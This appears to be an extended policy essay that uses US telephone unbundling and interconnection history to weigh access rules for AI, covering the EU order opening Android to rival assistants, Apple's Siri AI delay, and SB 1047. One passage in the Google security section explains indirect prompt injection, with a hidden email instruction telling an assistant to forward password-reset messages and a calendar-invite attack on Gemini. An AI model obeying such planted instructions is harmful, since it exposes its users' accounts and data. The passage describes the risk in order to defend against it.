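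The incumbents' two main complaints were that the FCC's method set rents too low and based them on the cost of a hypothetical network. A company that had spent $200 on its loop needed $40 a year to recover its costs, but had to rent the loop to a rival for $20. The FCC and the newcomers replied that prices based on past spending would preserve the incumbents' advantage. The Court also noted that a company in a competitive market cannot raise its prices to pay for old mistakes, because its competitors will undercut it.

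The second complaint was that nobody would build anything. A newcomer that built its own $100 loop would have costs of $20 a year. If the technology then improved, its competitors could rent a loop from the incumbent for $10.50, so newcomers and incumbents would do better to wait.

The Court answered that rents would not fall so fast, since state regulators took time to revise them and one newcomer's better equipment would not lower them until others could get it. It also relied on the newcomers' statement that they had invested $55 billion in new facilities from 1996 to 2000, which the incumbents did not dispute. The rules therefore did not stop investment, but it is unclear from that figure whether they increased it, because nobody knows how much the newcomers would have built without cheap leases, and those years were also a stock market boom.

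Changing the assumed life of a loop could move its rent from $18 to $24.50, and regulators in every state had to settle such questions piece by piece. Incumbents had once preferred to assume long lives, which kept the book value of their equipment high and justified higher charges to customers. Under the new method a shorter life raised the rent, so they now argued that regulators allowed too little for depreciation. Regulators typically received an economic model from each side and took some figures from both.

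### Ten years in court

The FCC also had to decide which pieces newcomers could lease. Congress had told it to consider whether lacking access to a piece would "impair" a newcomer's ability to offer its service, but had not defined the word. The FCC needed four attempts to find a definition the courts would accept.

| FCC order | When a newcomer could lease a piece | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Whenever doing without it would raise costs or lower quality at all | The Supreme Court rejected this in 1999. |
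| 1999 | When doing without it would "materially" reduce the newcomer's ability to compete | The D.C. Circuit rejected this in 2002. |
| 2003 | When doing without it would probably make entry "uneconomic", with states deciding the exceptions | The D.C. Circuit rejected this in 2004. |
| 2005 | When a "reasonably efficient" competitor could not enter profitably without it | The D.C. Circuit upheld this in 2006. |

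In 1999 the Supreme Court confirmed that the FCC could set the pricing method for the whole country, which state regulators and incumbents had disputed. But it rejected the FCC's list of network pieces that incumbents had to share, partly because the agency had ignored whether newcomers could get them elsewhere. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit objected that the FCC had not separated the start-up costs every new business faces from costs linked to natural monopoly, where a second network would be wasteful. In 2004 the same court asked whether entry had to be "uneconomic" for any newcomer, however inefficient, or only for the best one.

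The order that survived based some of its rules on numerical thresholds. For example, a newcomer could no longer lease a line that carried 24 calls at once if the local telephone building served at least 60,000 business lines and four competitors had fibre connections there. The order also ended newcomers' right to lease switches to serve ordinary households, but gave them a year to adjust.

*The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 2*, from the R Street Institute, counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in the first three orders. It quotes a telecom lawyer who said in 2003, "My children will go to college on this stuff."

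An agency that wrote similar rules for AI could find them even harder to defend in court. The FCC won in 2002 and 2006 because judges deferred to its reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright*. Congress would therefore need to say exactly what AI companies must share, or clearly leave that choice to the agency.

### What happened to the newcomers

The most popular way to compete was to lease everything, including the loop, the switch and the trunk lines. By 2004 newcomers, including AT&T and the long-distance company MCI, served more than 15 million lines this way. Once it became clear they would lose the leased switches, this business collapsed. AT&T stopped looking for new residential customers in 2004. SBC, one of the regional Bell companies, bought AT&T the following year and took its name, and Verizon bought MCI.

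Covad rented loops and used its own equipment to sell broadband over them. It went bankrupt in 2001 but recovered, and it brought the 2006 case.

Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, conclude that the sharing rules imposed large costs and did very little for competition. Their conclusion carries extra weight because both worked on the government's side. Jonathan Nuechterlein is listed as a government lawyer in the 1999 Supreme Court case, and Howard Shelanski was the FCC's chief economist in 1999 and 2000. They argue that companies could profit from leased capacity without inventing anything, and that the rules gave both incumbents and newcomers less reason to build. Real competition came from mobile and cable companies with their own networks. The share of American households with a landline fell from nearly 100 percent in 1996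 to about 25 percent.

Justice Stephen Breyer predicted in 1999 that meaningful competition would come from the parts of the business that companies did not share, and it did. However, the decline of the landline is weak evidence against leasing, because Americans would have bought mobile phones whatever it cost to rent a copper wire. The decline shows that the FCC spent ten years on a market that was about to shrink, but not how the rules affected prices or service in the meantime.

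### What economists have measured

Few studies isolate the effect of the American rules. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Hundt and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. In it, the economist John Mayo explains that mobile phones and the internet changed the industry just as the Act took effect, which makes the Act's own effect very hard to separate. He reports that telecom companies have invested $2.2 trillion since 1996 and that prices have fallen sharply, but he concedes that things might have gone even better without the Act.

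Studies that compare different places over the same period can partly avoid this problem. Mark Jamison, who edited the collection, cites a 2004 comparison of American states by the economist Robert Crandall and colleagues. In states where leasing cost more relative to building, lines on the newcomers' own networks grew faster relative to the lines they leased. This fits the incumbents' claim that cheap leases discouraged building. But higher rents reduce leasing, so the ratio of owned to leased lines could rise even if newcomers built nothing extra.

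Evidence from Britain is more favourable to sharing. Regulators there required BT, the former national monopoly, to rent its local loops to competitors, who installed their own broadband equipment in BT's buildings. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) used detailed data covering the whole country to study the effects of their entry. Entry increased the number of households with broadband only in the early years, but it continued to improve the quality of service because the newcomers offered better service than BT. Competition from cable, which did not have to share its network, increased adoption and improved quality. The main difficulty for such studies is that companies choose where to enter and may choose places that would have done well anyway.

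The British newcomers rented only the wire, which was too expensive to duplicate, and competed with their own equipment. The American companies that leased everything had little to offer except a lower price, and they lost their business when they could no longer lease the switches. Sharing seems to work better when it covers one narrow piece and leaves competitors room to improve the rest.

### Simpler rules that worked

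Customers took a long time to win the right to attach their own equipment to the telephone network, although it was a much simpler right than unbundling. The dispute began with the Hush-a-Phone, the privacy cup in the 1956 case that Tim Wu quoted. AT&T banned it and the FCC agreed, but after about eight years of litigation a federal appeals court ruled that customers could use harmless attachments.

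The Carterfone connected a telephone to a two-way radio, so someone at a remote work site, such as an oil field, could talk to a caller on the ordinary network. In 1968 the FCC extended the right to devices like this one. AT&T then required a protective connector between such devices and its network. According to Jamison, AT&T made the connectors expensive and hard to obtain. In the 1970s the FCC replaced them with published technical standards, so a manufacturer could test a product, register it and sell it without AT&T's cooperation.

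Number portability, the right to keep a telephone number when changing companies, came from the 1996 Act itself. Before then, customers who switched had to give everyone a new number. Nuechterlein and Shelanski call the rule a significant success, although companies had to upgrade their networks to route calls correctly. Mobile companies challenged the rule in court and lost in 2003.

The rules on number portability and device attachment were easier to enforce than unbundling. Regulators could check whether a number had moved or a device met the electrical standard, and they did not have to price the incumbent's network or predict which technology would win. Companies still had good reason to build, since number portability made it easier for a better network to attract customers.

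An access rule can also be unnecessary if customers can easily use several services at once. When the FCC approved AOL's merger with Time Warner in 2001, it imposed an interoperability mandate on AOL's instant messaging. It dropped the mandate in 2003 because many people were happy to use AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo messaging side by side. Most people could not do this with telephone companies in 1900, because they would have needed two lines and two telephones.

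As with instant messaging, a person can have several AI assistants on the same phone. But an assistant that has learned a user's habits and remembers months of conversations is harder to leave. Nuechterlein and Shelanski write that app users in general may not want to rebuild their history and preferences somewhere else. A right to take chat histories and saved preferences to another assistant would be the closest AI equivalent of number portability. It would be less complete, because another model may use the same history differently. Some companies may offer this voluntarily, as several large technology firms did in 2018 when they set up a shared project for moving users' data between their services.

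### Three readings for AI

In *Governing the AI transition* (2026), written for Brookings on the thirtieth anniversary of the 1996 Act, former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler argues that Congress was right to focus on who controlled the market and not try to predict the technology. He says technological transitions produce bottlenecks that turn into lasting private power. In 1996 the bottleneck was the last mile, the physical connection to the customer. In AI he sees possible bottlenecks at successive layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

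Wheeler also expects models to become commodities as open models and competition reduce the profit on them. He compares this with long-distance calling. When competition made long-distance service less profitable, AT&T moved into local service, and local companies later bundled voice, video and broadband to keep customers. He fears that AI developers will likewise build their own applications into customers' work and use their control of the lower layers to keep others out.

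He would first require companies to provide computing power, models and distribution on fair and non-discriminatory terms, subject to safety and national security. Regulators could then deal with harms through audits, consumer protection and antitrust law. He says the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. This is the weakest part of his argument, since the law can require access for auditors without requiring it for customers. Illinois, for example, will require audits of frontier developers from 2028 without making them sell to anybody.

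Wheeler's account of the Act is also less encouraging than his conclusion. The FCC took more than 100 actions to open the market, yet he writes that "scale won" and that much of the old AT&T came back together. He takes this as a reason for constant vigilance, but it could equally suggest that access rules can do little to offset the advantages of size.

Jamison reads the same history as a warning against what he calls managed competition. He thinks competition is a process of discovery whose result regulators cannot design in advance. The Act's lasting successes came where Congress removed legal barriers, for instance between local and long-distance companies. He also faults the Act for carefully distinguishing local from long-distance calls just as mobile phones and the internet were making the distinction meaningless. He warns that laws that sort AI by type of model, use or industry may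 become outdated in the same way.

Adam Thierer, who proposed the moratorium on state AI laws, worked with congressional committees on the 1996 Act as an analyst at the Heritage Foundation. In his chapter in the collection, he calls the Act essential but says it failed because Congress left the FCC too much discretion over network sharing and prices. He wants Congress to stop the FCC from becoming a federal AI commission. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, proposes such a commission in the same book.

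Jamison's history contains a good counterexample to his rule about categories. He says the FCC's older policy, which left data services unregulated but opened telephone lines to them, unintentionally created conditions for the World Wide Web to flourish. So a legal category combined with an access rule helped produce the competition he admires. Unlike the later sharing rules, the older policy did not require regulators to work out the cost of a hypothetical network.

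Jamison and Thierer make a stronger case against forced leasing at regulated prices than against access rules in general. Wheeler does not propose TELRIC for AI, but he leaves "fair" undefined, as the 1996 Act did with "impaired." If the law does not define a fair price, an agency or a judge will have to.

### Is a model like a telephone line?

The case for unbundling rested on particular features of the local loop. Only some of these features apply to access to AI models and to cloud computing, in which companies rent processing power in someone else's data centre.

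| Feature | Telephone line | Cloud computing | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Usually one wire per home | Several suppliers, but three companies have most of the market and moving stored data can be costly | Several suppliers, which a business can use together, but few make the most capable models |
| Pace of change | Slow; a loop can last a decade or more | Fast; much better chips arrive every year or two | Very fast; leading developers release new models every few months |
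| Measuring quality | Easy; a line has a known capacity, and calls connect or fail | Fairly easy; customers can check the type of chip, its speed and any outages | Partly possible; speed and errors are easy to measure, but the quality of answers is not |
| Effect of serving a rival | The loop still serves one home | Takes up chips the owner could use | Takes up computing power for every answer |

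The differences matter most for prices. Suppose a cloud company buys a chip for $30,000, and two years later a new chip that does the same work costs $15,000. Under the FCC's method, the company would have to rent out the old chip as though it had cost $15,000. Telephone companies had the same problem, but copper wire changed slowly. A cloud company would face this problem with almost every purchase, so it would be rational for it to buy fewer chips.

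Setting a regulated price for access would be harder for AI models than for telephone networks. Better training methods keep reducing the cost of matching an existing model, so a price based on the cheapest way to make an equivalent today could soon fall to little more than the cost of running it, leaving little to pay for the next model. A price based on past spending would avoid this, but it would repay developers for failed experiments and wasteful training runs. Regulators would have to separate those from useful research, with less information than the developers have.

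Scarcity is another difference. When Covad rented a loop from Verizon, Verizon lost a customer but gave up no capacity it needed elsewhere. If an AI developer has to lend chips to a competitor when it is short of them, its own customers get slower service. An access rule for AI therefore needs a way to ration capacity, which the rules for renting loops hardly needed.

A rule against discrimination avoids some of these problems, because regulators would compare how a company treats different customers instead of calculating its costs. The interconnection section of the 1996 Act is a useful model. It required a connection "at least equal in quality" to the one the incumbent gave itself. That test is fairly practical for cloud computing, since outsiders can measure speed and outages. For models, it covers speed and usage limits but not the disputes that matter most to customers, such as whether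 a model has got worse without any announcement. Price is harder still, because a developer that uses its model in its own product may not charge itself.

The proposals closest to true unbundling concern data, which search engines and AI developers both use to improve their products. In its search antitrust case against Google, the Justice Department asked a court in 2024 to make the company share its search index with rivals at marginal cost and give them user and advertising data without charge for ten years. The judge ordered a narrower version in September 2025. Unlike a wire, data can be shared while Google keeps using it, so the scarcity problem largely disappears.

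But the old arguments over scope and price remain, and privacy is now a concern too. A 2021 ProMarket essay compared an EU proposal for sharing search data with the American telephone rules and warned that openness can also let in people who misuse data. Facebook had opened its network to outside developers in 2007, and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica later exploited that access to take users' information.

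Nuechterlein and Shelanski would decide such cases by asking how much each additional piece of data improves the product. If the benefit levels off early, a smaller company can collect enough data itself, and sharing adds little. If it continues to very large volumes, the leader's advantage is closer to that of a telephone company with the only wire in the street. They think the answer differs between markets, which is a reason to measure it separately for search engines and AI assistants before ordering either to share data.

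## The EU order opening Android to rival AI assistants

The 1996 Act required local telephone companies to give competitors a connection at least as good as the one they gave themselves. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set a similar standard for AI assistants on phones. It ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to its Android phone operating system that its own assistant, Gemini, has.

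Access must be free, so nobody has to work out what a hypothetical network would cost. The hard question is which companies to trust with it, because an assistant with Gemini's powers can read its user's messages and place orders in the user's name. Google and the Commission disagree about who should decide.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 applies to gatekeepers, the very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission designates each gatekeeper for particular services. It designated Google for Android and seven other services in September 2023, and Google has had to comply since March 2024. None of these services is an AI assistant, so the Commission's power in this case comes from Google's control of Android, which about 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have.

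Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" steps to protect the system's integrity if it can justify them.

This resembles the old right to attach devices to the telephone network, but the more direct precedent is an antitrust case. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the information that rivals' server software needed to work with Windows. Microsoft lost its appeal in 2007, and the two kept arguing over how much it could charge for the information. The DMA imposes the duty in advance, so the Commission does not first have to prove that a company has harmed competition, and it requires companies to provide access for free.

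Article 6(7) does not list the features a phone maker must open, but the Commission can issue a specification decision that sets out what a particular gatekeeper must do to comply. The Commission has six months to finish and must publish a draft for comment. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, such a decision carries no fine, because the Commission takes no position on whether the company has broken the law. The decision is still binding, and if Google ignored it, the Commission could open a separate case and fine Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20 percent for repeated violations.

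### From the April draft to the July decision

The Commission opened the Android case on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures on 27 April. The Star's *EU tells Google to open Android to AI rivals* (2026) reports that Google called the draft an "unwarranted intervention" that would raise costs. Apple also filed a long response, citing its interest as a developer of operating systems. The Commission adopted the final decision on 16 July.

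The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open:

| What an assistant needs | Features Google must open | May Google require certification first? |
|---|---|---|
| A way for the user to call it | A long press on the home button; a spoken wake word, even when the screen is off | No |
| Live information from the phone | Input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
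| Knowledge of what the user is doing | Data that other apps store on the phone; suggestions based on the user's situation | Yes |
| The ability to act | Tasks that other apps offer to assistants; operating an app by imitating the user; changing phone settings | Yes |
| Computing resources | Google's AI models on the phone; running the assistant's own models there; working in the background | No |

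Suppose a user's partner messages to ask when the user's flight lands. An assistant with all these features can notice the message, find the flight number in the user's email, suggest a reply and later book a taxi. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, explains that rivals could not realistically compete if their assistants were unable to do any one of these steps. An assistant that can understand the request but cannot open the taxi app will lose users to one that can do both.

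The order requires parity with Gemini but does not prescribe a technical design. When Google adds a function to any of the 11 features, it must offer that function to rivals as soon as its own services get it. The duties are therefore not tied to particular pieces of equipment, as they were under the network-sharing rules of 1996. But parity is harder to check than a numerical standard. In a 2025 order about iPhones, the Commission set explicit speeds for one type of wireless connection. Wolters Kluwer found that the April draft on Android was less consistent in setting such benchmarks.

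The final decision is more lenient than the draft. Google must open the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, whereas the draft set deadlines in early 2027. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Google has been subject to Article 6(7) since March 2024, so rivals will get equal access more than three years after the duty began. The Commission also reduced the number of progress reports Google must routinely prepare for publication, which will make it harder for competitors to spot problems and complain.

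### Who certifies Google's rivals

The largest change since April is that Google may reserve the five features marked "yes" in the table for assistants that meet published standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google must release draft terms by 1 February 2027, then release final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May. Google or an independent certifier should answer each applicant within four weeks.

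Under the Android order, Google will judge whether a competitor is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", a condition with no agreed test. Google also approves the outside certifiers and can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. According to Wolters Kluwer, letting Google make this judgment contradicts the Commission's 2025 order on iPhones, which made them work better with other companies' watches and headphones. In that order, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper could not use its own discretion to choose who benefits from interoperability, and that "trust" was too subjective a reason for refusal.

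The telephone industry had the same trouble with AT&T's protective connectors, until the FCC replaced them with published technical standards. The Android scheme has independent certifiers and a four-week limit, which AT&T's customers lacked. But Google writes the first version of the standards, and no standard for AI agents is yet as precise as an electrical one. If Google sets vague conditions, a rival could spend months arguing over them while Gemini gains users.

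The Commission had a good reason to change its approach, since a badly designed AI assistant, unlike a watch, could empty its owner's bank account. Requiring Gemini to pass the same tests as its rivals, through an independent certifier, would have been safer. Google would then have had less reason to write conditions that are needlessly hard to meet.

### Google's security objections

In a short statement on the day, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google argued that phone makers already vet the assistants they build into their devices. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run security for Android, set out Google's case in detail in August in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. Twelve outside specialists also signed the post, and several of them work for testing and certification companies, which could gain business from stricter checks.

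Their main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an assistant will read. A criminal might send an email containing invisible text that tells the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages. An ordinary app would only display the email, but an assistant that can read email and send messages might follow the hidden instruction.

The risk is real, but it also applies to Gemini. In August 2025 security researchers showed that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation could make Gemini operate devices in a user's home. The argument therefore supports testing every assistant, and Google needs another reason to treat its rivals' assistants differently. Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that Google and the phone makers can see threats across the whole system and have more reason than an outside developer to protect the device.

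They object to three parts of the decision in particular:

- **Unvetted sensors.** Any app may ask for continuous background access to the microphone, camera and screen. The Commission replies that the same conditions of consent and awareness apply as for Google's own services. Google has the better of this argument. Under the decision it may demand certification before an assistant dims the screen, but not before one listens all day.
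- **A way round the checks.** Users must be able to give restricted powers, such as control of other apps, to an assistant that nobody has certified. This respects the user's choice, but fraudsters already talk people through security warnings over the phone, and would do the same here.
- **Outside certifiers.** Kleidermacher and Liderman write that an app could qualify through a third party without any oversight by Google. This seems overstated if, as Wolters Kluwer reports, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certificates.

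The Commission also points to user consent and to EU privacy and cybersecurity laws, which still apply. It says phone makers will not have to pay for added hardware, because the duties cover only what a device can already do.

### What changes when the connected product can act

Regulators could test a telephone attachment once and expect it to behave the same way for years. An AI assistant can change overnight when its developer replaces the underlying model, so certifiers would need to retest it after every major update.

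User consent is also a weaker justification for opening Android than it was for opening the telephone network. A faulty answering machine mostly harmed the person who attached it, but an assistant that reads a user's messages also exposes everyone who wrote to that user, without their consent. The DMA does not settle who pays if a rival's assistant sends money to a fraudster. Google wants the final say over certification partly because the user would probably blame the phone.

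The security questions the order raises are about fraud and privacy and have little to do with the catastrophic risks that frontier safety laws address. The Commission wrote the order to stop Google from using Android to win the market for assistants, and the order treats security as a ground for limiting access. Certification covers whether an assistant can safely use a phone. It does not determine whether anyone may release the underlying model, and the EU handles dangerous models separately under the AI Act. The order could still affect safety indirectly, because it will give more companies' agents deep access to hundreds of millions of phones.

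### Apple keeps Siri AI off European iPhones

Apple raised similar fears in June 2026, when it unveiled Siri AI, a new version of its assistant. It announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get Siri AI with that year's software. Apple said EU regulators wanted it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". It had proposed launching Siri AI immediately and gradually introducing a Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants would use the same features, over 18 months.

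The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching products in Europe. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) quotes him describing Apple's plan as a request for an 18-month exemption. Regnier compared the Commission to a police officer, who cannot exempt a driver from the speed limit. He and Apple seem to be describing the same proposal, under which Siri AI would have had capabilities that its rivals were still waiting for. Apple saw this as a careful rollout, while the Commission saw it as a head start.

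Apple offers Siri AI in the EU on Mac computers, whose operating system the Commission has not designated. This suggests that Apple held it back on phones because of the DMA. It also fits the Commission's view that Apple is choosing not to share, since Apple thought Siri AI itself was safe enough for European customers.

MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* points out that Google took the opposite course from Apple, putting Gemini on European phones first and dealing with the regulators later. Gemini now keeps most of its advantage until August 2027, a little over a year after the decision, while the Commission refused to give Apple 18 months. The Commission can fairly reply that Google needed time to rebuild features already in use. But a gatekeeper that compares the two cases will conclude that it is better off launching first.

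Apple could also respond in a way that telephone companies could not, by withholding a new feature from 27 countries, which also harms its customers there. A local telephone company that disliked an access rule needed regulators' permission to stop serving a region. Tim Cook of Apple and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, held a video call on 30 June. The talks were "constructive", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, but Siri AI remained blocked.

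### Search data and Google's appeal

On the same day as the Android decision, the European Commission told Google how to share search data. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that from January 2027 Google must share anonymised data with rival search engines and with AI chatbots that search the web, at a price set by a formula. Before sharing, Google may assess whether a particular company poses serious security or privacy risks.

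*Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google appealed against both decisions to the EU's General Court on 29 September. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, argued that people ask Google about illnesses and relationships, and that sharing their queries without enough protection would cause "irreversible harm". He also said the Android order would "weaken vital security protections" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*).

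An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it, so Google has to keep preparing. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a ruling.

### What the messaging mandate achieved

Article 7 of the DMA also copies telephone interconnection, much more closely. It requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to exchange messages with other services on request, and it covers Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta had to be ready to connect one-to-one texts and files in 2024 and group chats in 2025, and voice and video calls are due in 2027. The connection must preserve end-to-end encryption, so that only the sender and recipient can read a message.

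WhatsApp's duty to connect with other messaging services has had little effect. Meta announced the first two connections, with the small services BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025, about 20 months after the duty began. Signal and Threema, which compete on privacy, refused to take part because they did not want to depend on WhatsApp's handling of their users' data. WhatsApp users also have to switch the feature on. As with instant messaging in 2003, most people who want to reach someone on another service install a second app.

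This is weak evidence about the Android order, because a service using the messaging mandate had to connect to a direct competitor, which gave its users one less reason to recommend it to friends. An assistant needs access to the phone's features, not a connection to Gemini, and its developer gains whether or not other developers apply.

A better comparison is the DMA's rule on browsers, which makes Apple ask iPhone users to choose one. The Commission cites Mozilla's report that Firefox use on iPhones then roughly doubled in France and Germany. Firefox started from a small share, so doubling it did not threaten Apple's Safari. If the same happens with assistants, the order will help smaller companies without displacing Gemini, which comes with the phone.

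### WhatsApp chatbots and Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The messaging mandate does not cover chatbots. Companies such as OpenAI had offered their assistants as WhatsApp contacts. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots starting in January 2026, but it kept its own assistant in the app and still allowed businesses to use AI for customer service. Meta said the chatbots put a heavy load on a system it had built for businesses to talk to customers.

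Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change, and the Commission opened a case under ordinary antitrust law. ChatGPT has since returned to WhatsApp, according to Notebookcheck. Where regulators made Meta readmit chatbots, it began charging the chatbot companies for messages, reviving the old question of what access should cost. The Android order avoids that question by requiring free access. It can do so because a phone's owner has already paid for the phone, whereas Meta has to carry every message on its own computers.

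In the United States, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025 to keep an AI agent off its site. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued under federal and California laws against unauthorised computer access, alleging that Comet had disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept accessing the site after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a customer should be able to do whatever the customer may do.

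This suit follows an older dispute over social networks. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's accounts from several networks in one place, and it logged in to Facebook with its users' permission. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that the company broke federal law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop, even though its users had consented. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney followed similar reasoning and barred Comet from customers' Amazon accounts, though the Ninth Circuit soon put that order on hold.

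Perplexity's position sounds like *Carterfone*, since a customer wants to use a harmless tool of their own choosing. But the Carterfone attached to a network that carried everyone's calls, while Amazon is more like a shop receiving a call, and telephone law did not oblige a shop to sell to everyone who called. Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse an agent that does not look at advertisements and competes with its own shopping assistant. A ban aimed at a competitor deserves more suspicion than one that applies to every agent, including Amazon's.

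The Android order could produce the same dispute in Europe. Assistants can perform the tasks an app offers them only if the app's developer agrees. For screen automation, in which the assistant operates an app by imitating its user, the Commission mentions only the user's consent in its account. Assistants might therefore use a shop's app even if the shop refuses to offer them tasks, and Article 6(7) does not make clear whether the shop could block them.

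### Open protocols

Companies can also agree to connect without a legal order. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets AI assistants use other software. An airline that adopts it runs a small program that lists the actions it offers, such as searching for flights, and the information each one needs. Any assistant that follows the protocol can read the list and request an action. Each company builds its own side once, so connecting five assistants to a hundred services takes 105 implementations instead of 500 separate connections.

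OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol within months, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software. The protocol spread because its sponsors and the services that joined all wanted more connections, so no regulator had to calculate a price or define a network element.

The protocol does not oblige anyone to connect. An airline can leave out the actions it wants customers to perform on its own website, or accept some assistants and reject others. Amazon could adopt the protocol and still exclude Perplexity. An app developer also cannot use it to get access to Android's wake word, because Google alone controls that feature and its own assistant benefits when rivals lack it.

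Companies can also withdraw from open standards once they no longer need them. Google's chat service exchanged messages with other providers through an open protocol, but in 2013 Google replaced it with Hangouts, which dropped that support. An AI company with a small share of users has a strong reason to favour open connections, but may lose that reason if it dominates the market.

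## Internet layers and the argument for regulating uses, not models

The companies that adopted the Model Context Protocol agreed on a simple common way to exchange data and let anyone build on top of it, as the internet's engineers had done decades earlier. Internet policy developed around that design, and people who debate AI policy now describe AI as a stack of layers too. Many of them want the law to regulate only the top layer, where people use AI, and not the models underneath. That was a central argument against SB 1047, the California bill on large-scale models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

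### A simple network with the intelligence at its edges

Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, explains that engineers designed the internet in response to an AT&T-controlled telephone system that stifled innovation. They divided it into layers. The bottom layer is physical networks, such as phone lines, cable and satellites. The next is the Internet Protocol, a set of shared rules for addressing and forwarding small packets of data. The top layer is applications, such as email, the web and search engines. Someone who invents a new application can offer it worldwide without a network company's permission.

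This design follows the end-to-end principle, which keeps the network simple and puts the intelligence in the computers at its edges. Saltzer, Reed and Clark set out the reasoning in the early 1980s in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. When one computer sends a file to another, a failing disk, a memory fault or noise on the line could damage it. Checking each packet in transit catches only the damage from noise. The receiving computer still has to compare the finished file with the original, and once it does, the network's own checks only save time.

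"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives an example from MIT, where programmers trusted a network that checked data on its way from one relay machine to the next, but not while the data sat in a relay's memory. One relay was swapping pairs of bytes in memory, about once in every million bytes, and it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to correct the files by hand from old printouts. On this reasoning, a function belongs in the part of the system that has enough information to perform it completely.

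The paper is about engineering, but lawyers and regulators based a policy on the same design. Reid sums up the policy as "neutrality for networks, laissez faire for applications". Advocates wanted rules against discrimination by internet providers because each provider controls the only path to its subscribers. For applications, Congress passed Section 230 and declared that the internet should remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

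The policy changed as some applications became powerful. By 2021 a few social media companies were so large that Texas and Florida passed laws limiting their freedom to remove users and posts, and Texas called them common carriers. Reid thinks that label settles very little, because regulators wrote the older rules for telephones, cable and broadcasting to suit each technology, and those rules do not form one body of law.

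### The AI stack

Tom Wheeler lists chips, cloud computing, models and applications as possible bottlenecks in AI. People in the field call these layers the "AI stack". An airline's booking assistant, for example, is an application that runs on a developer's model, which runs on chips in a cloud company's data centre.

The AI stack shows clearly who depends on whom, but its layers do not correspond well to those of the internet. The Internet Protocol is a published standard that nobody owns, and it does little more than address and forward packets. A foundation model usually belongs to the company that trained it, and it does most of the processing for the applications built on it. Putting the model in the middle of the stack, where the protocol was, also puts the intelligence there, which is the opposite of end-to-end design.

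Critics of SB 1047 wanted to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models free. Internet policy had done the reverse, putting duties on the general-purpose layer and leaving applications mostly unregulated. The critics did have a narrower precedent, since network companies are generally not responsible for what customers do over their lines.

### SB 1047 and its critics

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. In its final form, it required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state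 attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The bill also put duties on companies that rent out computing power for training, so it covered two layers below the application, the model and the computing power.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, led much of the opposition to SB 1047. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, said there should be "zero liability at the model layer" and that the law should pursue people who misuse models. An industry coalition objected, in a letter published by the trade association SIIA (2024), that developers could be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". In September, 228 people signed an *Open Letter* asking for a veto. One of them, the game audio developer John Twigg, wrote, "Regulate applications (bio terror,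 fraud) not tools (llm, gen ai)".

Some opponents misdescribed the bill. Midha said developers would have to prove that their models couldn't possibly be used to cause the listed harms, which Lovely disputes in *Lies and deception*. By August the bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty, as a16z itself acknowledged in a letter to Wiener that month.

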